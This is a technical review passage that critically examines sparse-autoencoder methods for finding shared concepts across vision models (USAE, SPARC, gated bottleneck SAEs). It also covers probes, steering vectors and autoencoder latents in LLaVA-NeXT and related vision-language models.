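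Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. A latent's number of shared firings correlated with its energy at 0.63, and at 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 shared firings. But they define energy from average activation, and a latent that fires often tends to have both a high average and many shared firings, so the correlation could come largely from how common a concept is. Energy also measures a latent's contribution to reconstruction, which may differ from its effect on the model's output.

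The shared latents include some for dog faces, bolts and keypads, as well as colours and textures. Latents that fire only for DINOv2 tend to respond to geometry, such as lines converging on a vanishing point or the top face of a box. This fits DINOv2's training, in which it learned to produce matching outputs for different crops of a picture. Some latents that fire only for SigLIP respond to both an object and its written name, such as star shapes and the word "star", much as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron does. The team named all of these latents by looking at images, and did not measure how many dog faces the dog-face latent misses.

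They also compared the universal dictionary with separately trained ones, pairing the decoder directions as closely as possible. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, and 38 per cent of latents matched for the ViT, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP. The team takes the low figures as a sign that universal training finds concepts that separate training misses. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest a simpler explanation, since two ordinary autoencoders with different starting weights would also learn many different latents. The test used random vectors as its baseline, but a second ordinary autoencoder would have been more informative.

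### How SPARC chooses a common set of latents

A USAE encourages models to use the same latents but does not require it. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) added this requirement in *SPARC* and included text. Their main dictionary has 8,192 latents and covers three sources of activation vectors, called *streams*: DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. They trained it on about 1.7 million captioned photographs from Open Images, a collection with labels for hundreds of kinds of object. Each photograph provides one vector from each image encoder, and its caption provides one from the text encoder.

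Each stream $s$ has its own encoder, which gives every latent a score:

$$h^s = W_{\text{enc}}^s (x^s - b^s) + c^s .$$

SPARC adds the scores of the three streams and keeps the 64 latents with the highest totals. This common set $I$ then applies to every stream:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_s h^s,\; 64\Big), \qquad z^s_k = \begin{cases}\max(h^s_k, 0) & \text{if } k \in I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

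The streams share the same set of active latents, but each stream has its own activation strengths, because reconstructing DINOv2's vector may require a larger value for a given latent than reconstructing CLIP's.

In this invented example, the photograph shows a cat on a sofa, there are five latents, and SPARC may keep two.

| Latent | DINOv2 | CLIP image | CLIP text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
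| Cats | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Fur texture | 3.0 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Sofas | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Rooms | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Long captions | −0.8 | −0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

If latents were selected separately for each stream, the active ones would be fur texture and cats for DINOv2, cats and rooms for CLIP's image encoder, and long captions and sofas for CLIP's text encoder. No latent would be active in all three. Cats and sofas have the highest summed scores, so selecting by sum makes both active in every stream. DINOv2 loses fur texture, its highest-scoring latent, so its reconstruction will probably be worse.

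Adding raw scores also gives more influence to streams with larger scores. If DINOv2's scores were three times as large, the totals would be 9.2 for cats, 8.4 for fur texture and 5.8 for sofas, and fur texture would replace sofas in the common set. The fur texture latent would still be zero in the text stream, because its score there is negative. A common set therefore does not quite guarantee that the same latents are active in every stream.

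Choosing latents together does not guarantee that they mean the same thing in each stream. SPARC's second component, the *cross-reconstruction loss*, is meant to ensure this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s E\big(x^s, D_s(z^s)\big) + \lambda \sum_{s \neq t} E\big(x^t, D_t(z^s)\big) .$$

$E$ is a normalised squared error and $D_t$ is the decoder of stream $t$. The first sum covers the reconstruction of each stream's vector from its own latents. The second covers the six reconstructions of one stream's vector from another's latents. If a latent were strong for cats in DINOv2 but for sofas in captions, the latents of the caption "an empty sofa" would make DINOv2's decoder add a cat to its reconstruction of the photograph. The second sum would penalise this error.

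### Comparing what a latent responds to in each stream

To check whether a latent has the same meaning in two streams, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test photographs that activated it most in each stream and counted their object labels. They call the resulting list of counts a concept profile. If label $c$ has the counts $u_c$ and $v_c$ in the two streams, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \Big(\sum_c \min\{u_c, v_c\}\Big) \Big/ \Big(\sum_c \max\{u_c, v_c\}\Big) .$$

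If one profile has 40 cats and 10 sofas and the other has 30 cats and 20 sofas, the overlap is $(30+10)/(40+20)$, or 0.67. The average overlap over all latents and pairs of streams was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for a USAE that the team trained on the same data.

The team also trained versions without the joint choice, without cross-reconstruction, and without either. The table also includes a test from the paper's appendix that uses a photograph's latents from CLIP's image encoder to search DINOv2's latents for the whole test set. The last column shows how often the same photograph ranked first.

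| Choice of latents | Cross-reconstruction | Profile overlap | Same photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | yes | 0.80 | 35.2% |
| Joint | no | 0.73 | 7.8% |
| Separate | yes | 0.26 | 36.6% |
| Separate | no | 0.17 | 0.0% |
| USAE | – | 0.22 | – |

With separate choices and no cross-reconstruction, the method amounts to three ordinary autoencoders with unrelated numbering. Its 0.17 is therefore roughly the overlap to expect by chance, presumably because labels such as "person" appear in many profiles. This version also confirms that counting active latents is a poor test of agreement. In 85.7 per cent of cases, a latent number was in use in all three streams, slightly more than SPARC's 84.4 per cent, even though the three latents sharing each number were unrelated.

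### How much of the overlap the method forces

Choosing latents jointly is enough to raise the overlap from 0.17 to 0.73, and cross-reconstruction adds another 0.07. So most of SPARC's agreement appears without any loss term that ties a latent's meaning in one stream to its meaning in another.

Some of this agreement follows automatically from the way SPARC works. Suppose the two image streams give a latent high scores for cats, while the text stream's score depends only on the length of the caption. The image scores dominate the sum, so SPARC activates the latent mostly for photographs of cats. The 50 strongest activations in the text stream then come from the longest captions of cat photographs, so the text profile consists mostly of cats and overlaps heavily with the image profiles, even though the text encoder contributes no information about cats.

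The search test supports the same conclusion. Removing cross-reconstruction from the jointly trained version lowers the success rate from 35.2 to 7.8 per cent, whereas removing the joint choice makes almost no difference. The paper does not specify how latents were chosen in this test. They were probably chosen separately for each stream, because a joint choice would have made a photograph's two sets of latents match exactly, and the search would have been easy even without cross-reconstruction. If so, cross-reconstruction accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the two image models when the joint choice is not imposed. Joint choice does help with captions. The full version ranked the right caption first for 3.4 per cent of photographs, compared with about 1 per cent when either component was missing and 9.8 per cent for CLIP's original embeddings.

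Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, examined the problem directly, though with language models. They trained SPARC on four models of about a billion parameters each and measured how closely a latent's activations agreed between models. SPARC showed more agreement than their own method when all the models chose latents together, which makes the models fire together "by construction", but less when each model chose alone. The average share of variance explained by SPARC's reconstructions also fell, from 0.73 to 0.61. Most of that drop came from Gemma 3, which fell from 0.63 to 0.25, while the other models lost only 0.02 to 0.04.

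Ognev and colleagues largely avoid the drop with two changes to training. They rescale the scores so that no model dominates the sum, and half the time they use the scores of one randomly chosen model to select the latents for all the models. With the penalty that Kaushik and colleagues use for CLIP, each embedding selects its own latents and is never forced to use a common set, so the encoder has learned any sharing that appears on new images.

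The overlap of 0.80 is for latents chosen with the help of a caption and a second image model. Someone who wants to find cats in uncaptioned photographs with DINOv2 has no caption to use, and the overlap may be lower when latents are chosen using DINOv2 alone.

The comparison with the USAE is also less clear than the overlap scores of 0.80 and 0.22 suggest. The SPARC team's USAE explained only 11 per cent of the variance in DINOv2's vectors, compared with 77 per cent in the original study. The two studies used different data, and the original encoded patches instead of whole images, but 11 per cent is low enough to mean that the SPARC team's USAE had barely learned to represent DINOv2. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) trained both methods on ImageNet with the three models from the original USAE study. Their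 USAE was better than SPARC at rebuilding a model's vectors from its own latents (0.61 of the variance against 0.55), but SPARC was much better at rebuilding them from another model's latents (0.41 against 0.20). SPARC's advantage in transferring information between models therefore seems real, but smaller than the overlap scores suggest.

### Label purity

The same latent can activate in two streams and still respond to many unrelated things. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues therefore measured *label purity*, the share of a latent's most activating photographs that carry the most common label among them. For the ten strongest activations, purity averaged 0.80 for both DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, and 0.73 for captions. The USAE's averages were between 0.55 and 0.64.

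Purity fell to 0.53 in all three streams when the team counted every photograph that activated a latent. Measured this way, purity is closer to a detector's precision. If each latent is named after its most frequent label, on average nearly half of the photographs that activate it do not carry that label. Some of those photographs may still show the object, because the labels in Open Images are incomplete. Conversely, a common label such as "person" can produce high purity even if the latent has little to do with people.

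### From a class name to latents and regions

The team used two rules to assign latents to objects, both based on labelled photographs. To show in pictures what a latent responds to, they named it after its most frequent label if the latent's purity among the top 50 photographs was above 0.3. This gave more than 500 latents for "person" and nearly 300 for "car", so many that the combined latents responded even to pictures containing neither a person nor a car.

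For a test on COCO, they instead selected every latent that was active at least 50 times for photographs of the class, and summed their activations. This rule favours latents that are active often over latents that are active only for the right object. For example, a latent for indoor scenes would qualify as a cat latent if it was active for 50 photographs of cats on sofas.

SPARC can also search a photograph for an object using only the object's name. The text stream turns a class name into latents, and their dot product with DINOv2's latents for a photograph measures how well the name and photograph match. Without the shared dictionary, DINOv2 could not be used with text queries. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used an existing gradient-based method to trace which parts of the photograph contributed to this score, and compared the resulting region with the object outlines in COCO. The table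 shows the mean overlap (IoU) between the two.

| Method | Through DINOv2 | Through CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Class name, joint choice | 0.143 | 0.138 |
| Class name, separate choice | 0.129 | 0.102 |
| Latents selected with labels, joint choice | 0.137 | 0.131 |
| Latents selected with labels, separate choice | 0.136 | 0.123 |
| USAE, class name | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| USAE, latents selected with labels | 0.096 | 0.035 |
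| CLIP's own similarity between image and class name | – | 0.157 |

DINOv2 comes close to CLIP's own similarity, which is impressive because DINOv2 was not trained on text and the dictionary was not trained on COCO. The regions are rough in every case. DETR, a model trained to detect objects, reached 0.305 with the same tracing method. The joint choice helps most when the search starts from a word, and it makes almost no difference for DINOv2 when labels are used to select the latents.

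SPARC sometimes failed to locate what a word named. It highlighted nearly the same region for a cat's ears, eyes and nose. In a bedroom it marked the bed for "wall", "lamps" and "pillows", and in a photograph of a dog on a lawn it marked the dog for "grass". CLIP's own similarity moved to roughly the right place in the bedroom and on the lawn. SPARC learns from only one vector per photograph, and that vector may mostly represent the main object. Some of SPARC's score on COCO could therefore come from highlighting the most prominent object, which is often the one named. A less prominent object, such as an umbrella at the edge of a street scene, would be a harder test.

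None of these tests changes a model's activations, so they do not show whether DINOv2 or CLIP uses the latents.

### One-latent probes on 432 object labels

The most direct comparison with labels in the SPARC study uses one-latent probes. Open Images has 601 labels, of which 432 applied to at least 50 test photographs. For each of these 432, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took all the photographs with the label and an equal number without it. They used 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for choosing a latent and 15 per cent for the final test. The rarest of these labels therefore had about 35 positive training examples.

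They reduced each latent to a yes-or-no value, depending on whether it was active, and shortlisted the 20 latents that were active for the most positive examples. For each latent on the list they trained a logistic regression, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the images set aside for choosing. Guessing 50 per cent every time gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. These are the average losses on the final test:

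| Choice of latents | Cross-reconstruction | CLIP image | CLIP text | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | yes | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| Joint | no | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Separate | yes | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Separate | no | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| USAE | – | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.649 |

A loss of 0.54 is hard to picture. One way to obtain it is with a latent that fires for half of the photographs with the object and for 4 per cent of those without it. It fires in 27 per cent of the balanced sample, and the object is present in 93 per cent of those cases. When the latent is silent, the object is present in 34 per cent of cases. The best possible loss for such a latent is

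$$0.27 \times 0.264 + 0.73 \times 0.643 \approx 0.54 ,$$

where 0.264 and 0.643 are the cross-entropies when it fires and when it does not. This probe is right 73 per cent of the time on the balanced sample. In an ordinary collection where 1 per cent of photographs show the object, the same latent would have a precision of only 11 per cent, because 4 per cent of a large number of other photographs would swamp the real finds.

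Three unconnected autoencoders (fourth row) did better than the full SPARC in every stream. The shared dictionary is therefore a worse choice for anyone who only wants to detect objects with one model, and most of the gap comes from cross-reconstruction. Adding the cross-reconstruction loss to the joint version raised the probe loss on captions from 0.494 to 0.565, plausibly because a caption's latents then also have to account for visual details that the caption leaves out. Choosing the active latents jointly does little harm by itself, although the comparison may understate the harm because the caption helps to decide which latents are active for a photograph. If the caption mentions a cat, the cat latent is more likely to be active in DINOv2's stream as well.

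In the version with separate choices, cross-reconstruction slightly improved the probes on both image streams. Training an image encoder's latents to reconstruct caption embeddings may make them more likely to represent things that people mention, which are often objects.

The study includes no linear probe trained on the full activation vectors, so its losses can be compared with chance but not with what a full probe would achieve. DINOv2's best latent beats guessing by 0.15, but a full probe on the same photographs might gain only a little more or several times as much. The yes-or-no values also limit the probe on single latents, because they remove the difference between a strong response to cats and a weak response to foxes.

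A shared dictionary represents models less accurately as their number grows. SPARC explained 69 per cent of the variance of DINOv2's vectors when trained on three streams, but 38 per cent when trained on ten encoders at once.

### Separating shared latents from private ones

USAE and SPARC have to fit everything into one set of latents, including features that only one model has. Zhu and Luo's *gated bottleneck sparse autoencoder*, published in November 2026, sets some latents aside for such features. It first converts the vectors of every model to 768 numbers with a fixed random projection, then passes them all through a single encoder with 6,144 latents, of which at most 32 are active for each patch. Each latent $k$ has a learned gate $g_k$ between 0 and 1 that divides its activation between a shared dictionary $D^{\text{sh}}$ and a private dictionary $D_i^{\text{pr}}$ for model $i$:

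$$\hat a_i = (g \odot z_i)\, D^{\text{sh}} + \big((1-g)\odot z_i\big)\, D_i^{\text{pr}} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A penalty on $g_k(1-g_k)$ pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. A second part of the loss encourages good reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone, which keeps the private dictionaries from doing most of the reconstruction. A third encourages different models to activate the same shared latents on the same patch.

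On the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared and private dictionaries together explained about 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 71 per cent for separate autoencoders. The shared dictionary explained about 54 per cent by itself and the private ones 11 per cent. In the examples Zhu and Luo show, shared latents respond to things such as clouds and children, while DINOv2's private latents respond to geometric structure, as Thasarathan and colleagues also found.

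Zhu and Luo compare their 54 per cent with SPARC's 41 per cent for rebuilding one model's vectors from another's latents, but the two tasks differ. In Zhu and Luo's task, each model's own vectors determine which shared latents are active, so a "shared" latent could be active for DINOv2 on some patches and for SigLIP on others.

There is reason to think that this happens. Suppose the three models activated exactly the same shared latents with the same strengths. The shared dictionary would then produce the same vector $r$ for all three. Random projections make the models' vectors $a_1, a_2, a_3$ for a patch nearly perpendicular, and if each has length one, the best $r$ is their average, which gives

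$$\lVert a_i - r \rVert^2 = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3} .$$

If the models agreed perfectly, the shared dictionary could therefore explain only about a third of the variance. It explains more than half, so the models must use it in partly different ways. A search test with four models supports this. When a photograph's shared reconstruction from one model was used to search 5,000 photographs in another, the same photograph came first only 3 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance (0.02 per cent) but far below what a common vocabulary would produce.

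The study includes linear classifiers trained with labels on the full projected vectors. They named the correct ImageNet class for 85 per cent of images with the ViT, 75 per cent with SigLIP and 69 per cent with DINOv2. After the USAE reconstructed the vectors, accuracy was 82, 69 and 66 per cent, so the shared dictionary preserved most of the information about objects. Accuracy on the gated method's shared reconstructions was 86 per cent. This figure appears to combine all three models. If so, the fair comparison is with the ViT's 85 per cent, rather than the 76 per cent average that Zhu and Luo report for the projected vectors.

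They also used a linear classifier to test whether a few latents are enough to determine its decision. For each image, they ranked the latents by their contribution to the score of the correct class. With only the top ten shared latents, the classifier gave the same answer as with the full reconstruction for 62 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the model. Without those ten, agreement fell to between 26 and 48 per cent. A few shared latents are therefore often enough to identify an object, but finding them required labels. The test also examined the decisions of the added classifier, not those of DINOv2 or SigLIP.

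## Probes, steering vectors and latents in LLaVA-NeXT

Unlike DINOv2 and SigLIP, LLaVA-NeXT describes images in words, so a researcher can change its activations and see how this affects the description. Rajaram and colleagues did this with ImageNet's object classes, and applied labelled probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to the same classes in the same model.

### Reading the class from the image tokens

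Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT, has 32 layers, and at each layer every image token has an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. For a given layer $\ell$, the team averaged these vectors over all $n$ image tokens of a picture $I$:

$$r_\ell(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{\ell,i}(I) .$$

They then trained a single linear layer on this average to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Probes at layers throughout the language model did about as well as classifiers trained on the output of dedicated image encoders.

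Much of this accuracy must come from CLIP, whose image encoder supplies the tokens. The probes show that the connector and the language model keep the information in a form a linear classifier can use, but the language model may have added little to it. ImageNet also suits the method because each photograph has one label, usually for a large object, so many of the averaged tokens carry information about it.

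### Steering from one class to another

To test whether the model uses this information, the team built a *steering vector* for each pair of classes, such as chicken and pizza. They averaged $r_\ell$ over images of the target class $A$ and over images of the original class $B$, and took the difference:

$$v_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{I \in A} r_\ell(I) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{I \in B} r_\ell(I) .$$

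They then gave the model a picture from class $B$ and added a multiple of $v_\ell$ to every image token at layer $\ell$.

A probe may put all its weight on a coordinate that the model doesn't use. A steering vector computed as a difference of means avoids this. If two coordinates both average 1 for cats and 0 for buses, the steering vector is (1, 1), so adding it changes whichever one the model uses. But the vector also contains everything else that differs between the two sets of photographs, such as colours and backgrounds.

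The team's examples show both the effect and this drawback. With a moderate push towards "pizza", the model described a live chicken as a roast one, and with a stronger push it described a pizza. It described hay bales on a farm, also steered towards "pizza", as a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. When steered towards "lemon", it first described a basketball player as holding a yellow object, "possibly a lemon or a grapefruit". At the strongest setting it mentioned only a person in a bright yellow top, so the "lemon" vector evidently also encoded a good deal of the colour yellow.

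To test this systematically, the team drew pairs of classes at random (50 according to the main text, 200 according to the appendix) and asked nine questions about each image, such as where you would expect to find the thing shown. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target class (the steering score). Both scores are necessary because a large enough vector can turn the answer into nonsense. The scores agreed well with people's judgements. In one check, people chose which of four classes best fitted an answer, and they chose the target more often when the answer's steering score was high.

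Steering changed the answers in the expected direction and worked best in the early to middle layers. However, three of the nine questions name one or both classes, which may have made the answers more likely to mention the target.

### Decodable but no longer used

Rajaram and colleagues suspected that steering weakens in deeper layers because the model has stopped using the image tokens by then. To test this, they set the activation vectors of all image tokens to zero at one layer before running the remaining layers. This ruined the output when done in the early layers, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect on the coherence of the descriptions. By then, the model seems to have copied the necessary information from the image tokens to the text tokens.

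This matters for probing because an object can remain decodable in a place where the model no longer needs it. Let $h_\ell$ stand for the image tokens at layer $\ell$ and $t_\ell$ for the text tokens after them. Each layer adds something to both:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + G_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad t_{\ell+1} = t_\ell + F_\ell(t_\ell, h_\ell) .$$

The answer depends only on the final text tokens. If $F_\ell$ stops depending on $h_\ell$ after layer 12, then changing $h_{20}$ cannot change the answer. But $h_{20}$ is $h_{12}$ plus whatever the layers in between added, so unless those layers cancel the information about cats, a probe at layer 20 will find it.

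Image tokens change slowly across layers. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that their cosine similarity to their starting values often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for text tokens it often drops below 0.4 by layer 4. High probe accuracy in late layers may therefore reflect little more than original information that the model has not overwritten.

Objects can also be read from the deep layers of a related model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, without labelled training. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) applied independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, to the model's image tokens. They used 740 photographs, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, and extracted 740 directions per layer. They counted a direction as object-selective if most of its 100 highest-scoring tokens lay on the same kind of object. Such directions were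 common in the early layers, rarer in the middle and more common again in the deep layers. The criterion is lenient, because LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens per image and one large object can cover more than 100 of them, so a direction that responded to a single photograph could pass.

Layer 12 is probably too early a cut-off for the content of an image description. The coherence score measures whether the text is well formed, so a fluent description of the wrong animal would still score well. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed the image tokens at various depths in LLaVA-1.5 and two other model families, and compared each caption's meaning with that of the unaltered model's caption. The captions came close to the originals only when the image tokens were kept until the later layers. The tokens could be removed earlier when the answer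 was a single token.

The cut-off also depends on the task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* that dropping all image tokens at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B had little effect on MME, a general test of visual questions. For questions about text in images, they had to keep the tokens until layer 24. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, was highest when they dropped the tokens at layer 20. None of these experiments used LLaVA-NeXT, but they suggest that a probe for cats at layer 14 may well read something the model still needs for some questions. Testing this for a particular object requires changing the activations at that layer and checking whether the model's answer about that object changes.

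### Training autoencoders on mixed tokens

ImageNet classes cover only part of what a picture contains, so the team also trained sparse autoencoders, one for each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Each has about 32,000 latents, eight times the length of the activation vector, and uses ReLU with a penalty on total activation. The team trained them on ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images, and mixed image and text tokens in every batch. After 1.5 billion training tokens, an average of only five latents were active per token.

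Rajaram and colleagues tested the reconstructions by substituting them for the original activations and asking the model three sets of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced only the image tokens, but it fell nearly to chance when they replaced all tokens, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They attribute this to the training data, which consisted mainly of captions with simple instructions, while the tests used harder multiple-choice questions.

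The good result for image tokens is weaker evidence in the deeper layers. If the model hardly uses the image tokens at layer 20 for a given question, even a bad reconstruction there would do little damage. Layer 8 is a much better test, because erasing the image tokens that early does serious harm.

### Writing a class vector as a sum of latents

The autoencoders learned without class labels, so their latents need not correspond to ImageNet's classes. To find out whether they do, Rajaram and colleagues tried to rebuild each steering vector $v$ from a few decoder directions $d_k$. They could not try every set of 20 latents out of 32,000, so they gave each latent a coefficient $x_k$ and a gate $z_k$ between 0 and 1, and used gradient descent to minimise

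$$1 - \cos(v, \hat v) + \lambda R, \qquad \hat v = \sum_k x_k\, z_k\, d_k .$$

$R$ is the expected share of gates that are open. Gradient descent can't minimise the number of open gates directly because that number changes only in whole steps. The method therefore makes each gate random during training, with a learned probability of being exactly zero, and penalises the probability that it is open. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents in the sum.

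In this invented example, $v$ leads from buses to cats and has length one, and the four decoder directions are perpendicular.

| Latent | Coefficient | Cosine similarity to $v$ with this latent and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat faces | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Bus windows | −0.5 | 0.86 |
| Fur | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Wheels | −0.3 | 0.99 |

When the directions are perpendicular, the similarity is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, so the second figure is $\sqrt{0.49 + 0.25}$. The coefficients here can be negative, unlike a latent's activation, because turning a bus into a cat means removing windows and wheels as well as adding a face and fur.

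The real steering vectors needed fewer than 100 latents for a good approximation, while random vectors needed many more. Individual neurons were worse than latents for building these approximations. Steering with an approximation made from about 20 latents worked nearly as well as steering with the full vector. The latents with positive coefficients were active for images of the target class, and those with negative coefficients were active for images of the original class.

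Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, because the autoencoder learned directions along which real activations vary, and any difference between two groups of real images lies largely along such directions. The difference between two random mixtures of photographs would have been a harder test. The steering results are more convincing because they show that the selected latents capture most of the part of $v$ that affects the output.

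The 20 latents also cover two classes, so each class has about ten if they divide evenly. This is another case of feature splitting, and it is unclear how well any one of them would detect or steer its class alone.

The search also starts from labels, because the steering vector comes from photographs that people have sorted into classes. The autoencoder supplies only the directions used to rebuild that vector. The experiment is good evidence that an unlabelled dictionary contains directions the model uses for known classes, but it does not show how to find them without labels.

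An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the model's answer can also change in other ways. The researchers adjusted an image's pixels step by step until the model's answer switched from one class to another. This usually changed the activations of hundreds of latents, and those that changed most seemed unrelated to either class. The altered images were hard to study because they often stopped producing the wrong answer when the question changed. Still, monitoring the latents for "cat" would probably not have revealed why the model called one of these images a cat.

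### Steering with the class name

In CLIP, a word's text embedding can help find the matching image feature. LLaVA-NeXT also processes words and images in one space, so a vector derived from the word "pizza" might steer image tokens without any labelled photographs. Rajaram and colleagues tried two versions. The first takes the difference between the vectors the model uses to output the two class names. The second passes the names through the language model and takes the difference between their activations at the steering layer. Neither worked better than random vectors, and both were far worse than the vectors from images.

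The team attributes this to image tokens coming to resemble text only in later layers, which the model does not use for captions. *LatentLens* suggests a more specific reason, which is that image tokens entering the language model already resemble the activations text has several layers later, because the image encoder has processed them heavily. A word vector from layer 8 may therefore match image tokens at layer 8 poorly, and one from a later layer might work better.

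Steering vectors from text can work in other models. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a vector for "red" from an autoencoder for Gemma 2, a text-only language model. They added it to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture in PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model built on Gemma 2. As they increased the vector's strength, the most likely colour word changed from yellow to orange to red.

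They also built a vector for spatial relations by averaging the activations of relevant words and subtracting the average for other words in the same sentences. Adding this vector to the text tokens raised the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2's accuracy on questions about spatial relations from 76.0 to 83.3 per cent. Adding it to the image tokens alone gave 78.7 per cent. These results do not contradict the failure in LLaVA-NeXT, because improving a general skill through the text tokens is different from making a model see a pizza. But they suggest that averaging a word's activations over several sentences, and searching for the best layer, may work better than using the bare class name.

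### Comparing latents and neurons by eye

Rajaram and colleagues also asked expert raters to interpret randomly chosen latents and neurons from the five layers. For each one, the raters saw examples from across its range of activation, with images and text shown separately. They described what the images had in common and what the text had in common, or marked the feature as uninterpretable. If the two descriptions matched, the feature counted as multimodal, like the CLIP neuron for Spider-Man.

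The raters could interpret most latents and most neurons. Latents did only slightly better, and the samples were small enough that the difference could easily be due to chance. More of the neurons responded only to text. The paper's sample sizes are hard to reconcile. It mentions 25 latents, 50 neurons and five layers, and a total of 250 features, but 25 latents and 50 neurons from each layer would make 375.

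Latents did clearly better than neurons in the sparse approximations, where both had to represent particular classes. This may be because many neurons have a recognisable theme but few match an ImageNet class, so representing a class takes more neurons.

The share of multimodal features rose in later layers, for both latents and neurons. Later layers therefore have more features whose text examples would also give the right name for their images, but steering the image tokens there has less effect. In the early layers, where steering works best, features are more likely to need names based on their images rather than on text.

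### Applying text-trained latents to images

LLaVA-type models are built on a trained language model, and some of these language models already have public autoencoders with descriptions of their latents. In *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?* (2024), Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested whether such latents also work on image tokens. They used a small LLaVA model built on Gemma 2B, and 16,384-latent autoencoders trained only on Gemma's text activations. The images came from CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes.

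They discarded latents that were active for more than 1,000 pictures, then listed the remaining latents that were active most often in each class of 100 pictures. The table gives the top latent for two classes and the number of pictures that activated it.

| Layer | Dolphins | Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | the title of a book, *The Blue Zones* (25) | weather conditions (24) |
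| 10 | underwater animals and marine research (88) | aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | ocean animals and their habitats (77) | divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The descriptions fit the pictures much better from layer 10 onwards, though not perfectly. At layer 12, a latent described as being about cloud computing was active on image tokens in 89 of the 100 pictures of clouds. It presumably responds to the word "cloud" in any sense, but a search of the descriptions for weather would miss it.

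The counts measure recall but not precision. A latent could be active for up to 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures and stay on the list, so one that was active for 88 dolphin pictures might have a precision as low as 9 per cent. CIFAR-100 also contains whales, sharks and several kinds of fish, and a latent for underwater animals should respond to those too.

The team then trained a linear classifier with labels on all the latents. For each picture they summed every latent's activation over the 576 image tokens and reduced the sum to a yes-or-no value. These are the reported scores, averaged over classes:

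| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Text-trained latents from all image tokens | 0.83 |
| Linear probe on the token that marks the end of the image | 0.48 |
| ResNet | 0.75 |
| The image encoder used in this LLaVA model | 0.85 |

The gap between 0.83 and 0.48 is weak evidence about how latents compare with probes, because the two classifiers received different information. The latents came from every part of the image, while the probe used a single token, where the model may never have gathered a summary of the image. A probe on the average of the image tokens, like the one Rajaram and colleagues used, would have been a fair comparison. The latents' score is close to the image encoder's own, which shows that text-trained latents preserve most of the information about these classes.

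Layer 10 gave better results than layers 6 and 17. Keeping only the few strongest latents for each token lowered the scores, so information about a class was spread over many latents, as in LLaVA-NeXT. Chen and colleagues describe the study as work in progress. They report in a footnote that an unfinished run on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had reached a macro F1 of 0.49 with latents from layer 6.

A follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), extended the approach to PaliGemma 2 and to photographs of flowers and Indian food. Yes-or-no values summed over all tokens again worked best overall, but the team calls its image results preliminary. On text, latents often outperformed probes trained on the model's activations, but those probes, too, used only the last token.

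Training on images still improves reconstruction. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the language model Mistral 7B. One trained on mixed images and text reconstructed the model's activations better than one trained on text alone, though some of its advantage came from having about twice as many latents active at a time (193 against 95). A text-only autoencoder trained on the original Mistral, which had no image training, did almost exactly as well as a text-only one trained on LLaVA-NeXT. Reusing an autoencoder from the base model therefore loses little compared with training a new one on text alone, and improving on either takes image data.

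## Testing latents against human annotations of birds and everyday scenes

Most of the latents described so far got their names from the images that activate them most strongly or from the closest word. Few of the studies counted how often such names are wrong, but Klotz and colleagues did. They used photographs in which people had marked what is present, found the latents that best fitted each annotation, and trained labelled probes on the same embeddings for comparison. They then edited photographs to change a single thing and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off accordingly.

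### The photographs and the autoencoders

CUB is a collection of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern. COCO photographs are labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each photograph, the team took an embedding from the last layer of a large CLIP model or a small DINOv2 model.

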